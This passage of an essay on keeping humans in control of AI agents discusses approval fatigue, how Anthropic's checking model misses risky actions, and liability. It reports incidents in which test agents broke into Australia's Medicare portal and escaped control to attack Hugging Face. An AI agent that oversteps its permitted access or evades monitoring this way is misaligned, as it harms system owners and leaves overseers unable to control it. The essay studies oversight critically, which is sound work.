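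Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Based on Anthropic's figures, users do seem to be adapting, but often by switching off requests for approval.

### Limits instead of approvals

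If people can carefully consider only a few decisions a day, it makes sense to save their attention for the ones that matter. Claude Code's "auto mode", the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, works roughly this way. The agent can read and search files without asking, and it can edit files inside the project because programmers can restore earlier versions. An AI model checks most other actions before they happen and can block them. After it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

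The checking model receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program) may want it to delete only the copies on their own computer, not the ones shared with colleagues. The user can clarify this better than any checking model can. A good system would therefore use software to look for danger and ask users what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review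 high-stakes changes to live systems.

Mitchell and colleagues also favour automated checks, reviews of grouped actions and limits on what agents may do unasked, so they agree with Anthropic on many of the tools. It is harder to know whether someone who sees only five steps a day will still understand the project well enough to judge them. An employer could test this by planting errors in those five steps after several months and checking whether these reviewers catch fewer than colleagues who still do some of the work by hand.

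### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In 2025 Mitchell, Ghosh and two co-authors argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. They compared the benefits and risks of AI systems at different levels of user control and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. For example, a person can ignore bad financial advice from a chatbot, but an agent with access to a bank account can act on it. They preferred agents that leave people with some control.

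Autonomy is only one source of risk, though. An agent that runs unattended on a sealed computer with invented data may be safer than one that asks permission before every bank transfer. The argument is strongest against agents that have both wide access and no limits. A ban would also achieve little if developers could comply by adding an approval button, since the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The 2026 paper addresses this problem by calling for effective oversight, not just a person's presence.

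Mitchell and colleagues say nobody has shown that developers can make human oversight unnecessary, as some people expect, by training AI systems to do what people want. They add that training on the approvals of inattentive users could make agents worse. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence is a good reason to keep limits on agents for now, but it does not settle whether people should ever remove those limits.

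### When a company's software misleads a customer

When a company's software misleads one of its own customers, deciding who should be held responsible is fairly easy. In a 2024 case, Air Canada's chatbot had falsely promised a bereavement discount, and the airline pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal replied that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

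The passenger knew which company had misled him and had kept a screenshot of the conversation. But if an agent breaks into someone's computer, the victim may have no dealings with the company that runs the agent and may not know about the break-in.

Approval requests can also move blame onto the user. Someone who approves the 80th request of the day without reading it has been careless. But the click is weak evidence that the user accepted the risk if the developer knows that people approve nearly everything and has found in its own tests that they miss most dangerous commands. Blaming only the user in that case would make them a moral crumple zone.

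### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and asked it to research spending on medicine. The agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government released to parliament.

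| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness |
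| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the incident and had used a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay between finding and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company also acknowledged that its models had taken actions it did not intend.

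Australia's criticism of the delay is fair. OpenAI sent its email roughly 83 days after the breach, and the government took another nine days to pass the message to the prime minister's office, which is also slow. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox, a normal place for an outsider to report a weakness, but it was reporting an intrusion by its own agent and could have telephoned.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the incident raised questions about whether anyone had broken the law. The government set up a taskforce to examine this and decide whether existing laws are adequate.

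Criminal offences usually depend on intent, so it could be hard to convict an employee who only asked a question about health spending. OpenAI can still be accountable as an organisation. It chose to run an agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and it found the incident only when it reviewed billions of earlier runs.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a larger incident. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and the employer of Mitchell and Ghosh. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

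California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and refusing to give investigators detailed information. The state's legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a community).

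OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without details, nobody outside the company can judge how serious most of the cases were.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also reported unauthorised hacking by their systems. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

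Other companies' failures are a good reason for industry-wide rules, but a weak defence for OpenAI. OpenAI has a better case if the labs did not know about the problem before July, because the attack would then have been harder to foresee. The court will therefore need to establish what the company knew and when.

OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Even if no human directed any of the individual actions, people decided how to test the agents and how closely to watch them. California's AB 316 also rules out the defence that the AI acted by itself.

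The state wants the court to order safer practices, take away any profits from misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled person instead could produce a far larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents might matter more than either penalty. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

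### What it would mean to keep humans in control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should benefit the public.

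Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on this at its November 2027 summit. The main obstacle may be the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. President Donald Trump has rejected international guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

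Burnham's principle cannot sensibly require a person to approve every step an agent takes, because people would approve most of the dangerous steps too. His first aim suggests a more useful standard, that people must notice when an agent goes wrong and be able to stop it in time. Regulators could test both by planting a forbidden action and timing how long the company takes to detect it and halt the agent. OpenAI would have failed this standard in Australia, where it took up to 54 days to find the breach.

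Prompt reporting needs a deadline. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a similar deadline had started when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident, Australia would have heard about it at least four weeks earlier. OpenAI took weeks to notice the incident, and a reporting deadline would not have changed that, so companies also need to monitor agents while they run.

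An agreement would also have to specify which humans must be in control. Users can reasonably decide what an agent does with their own files. But the Medicare portal belonged to the Australian government, and it had already rejected the agent's requests for some of the information. The humans in control must therefore include the owners of the computers that agents access, and neither the user nor the developer can give permission on their behalf.
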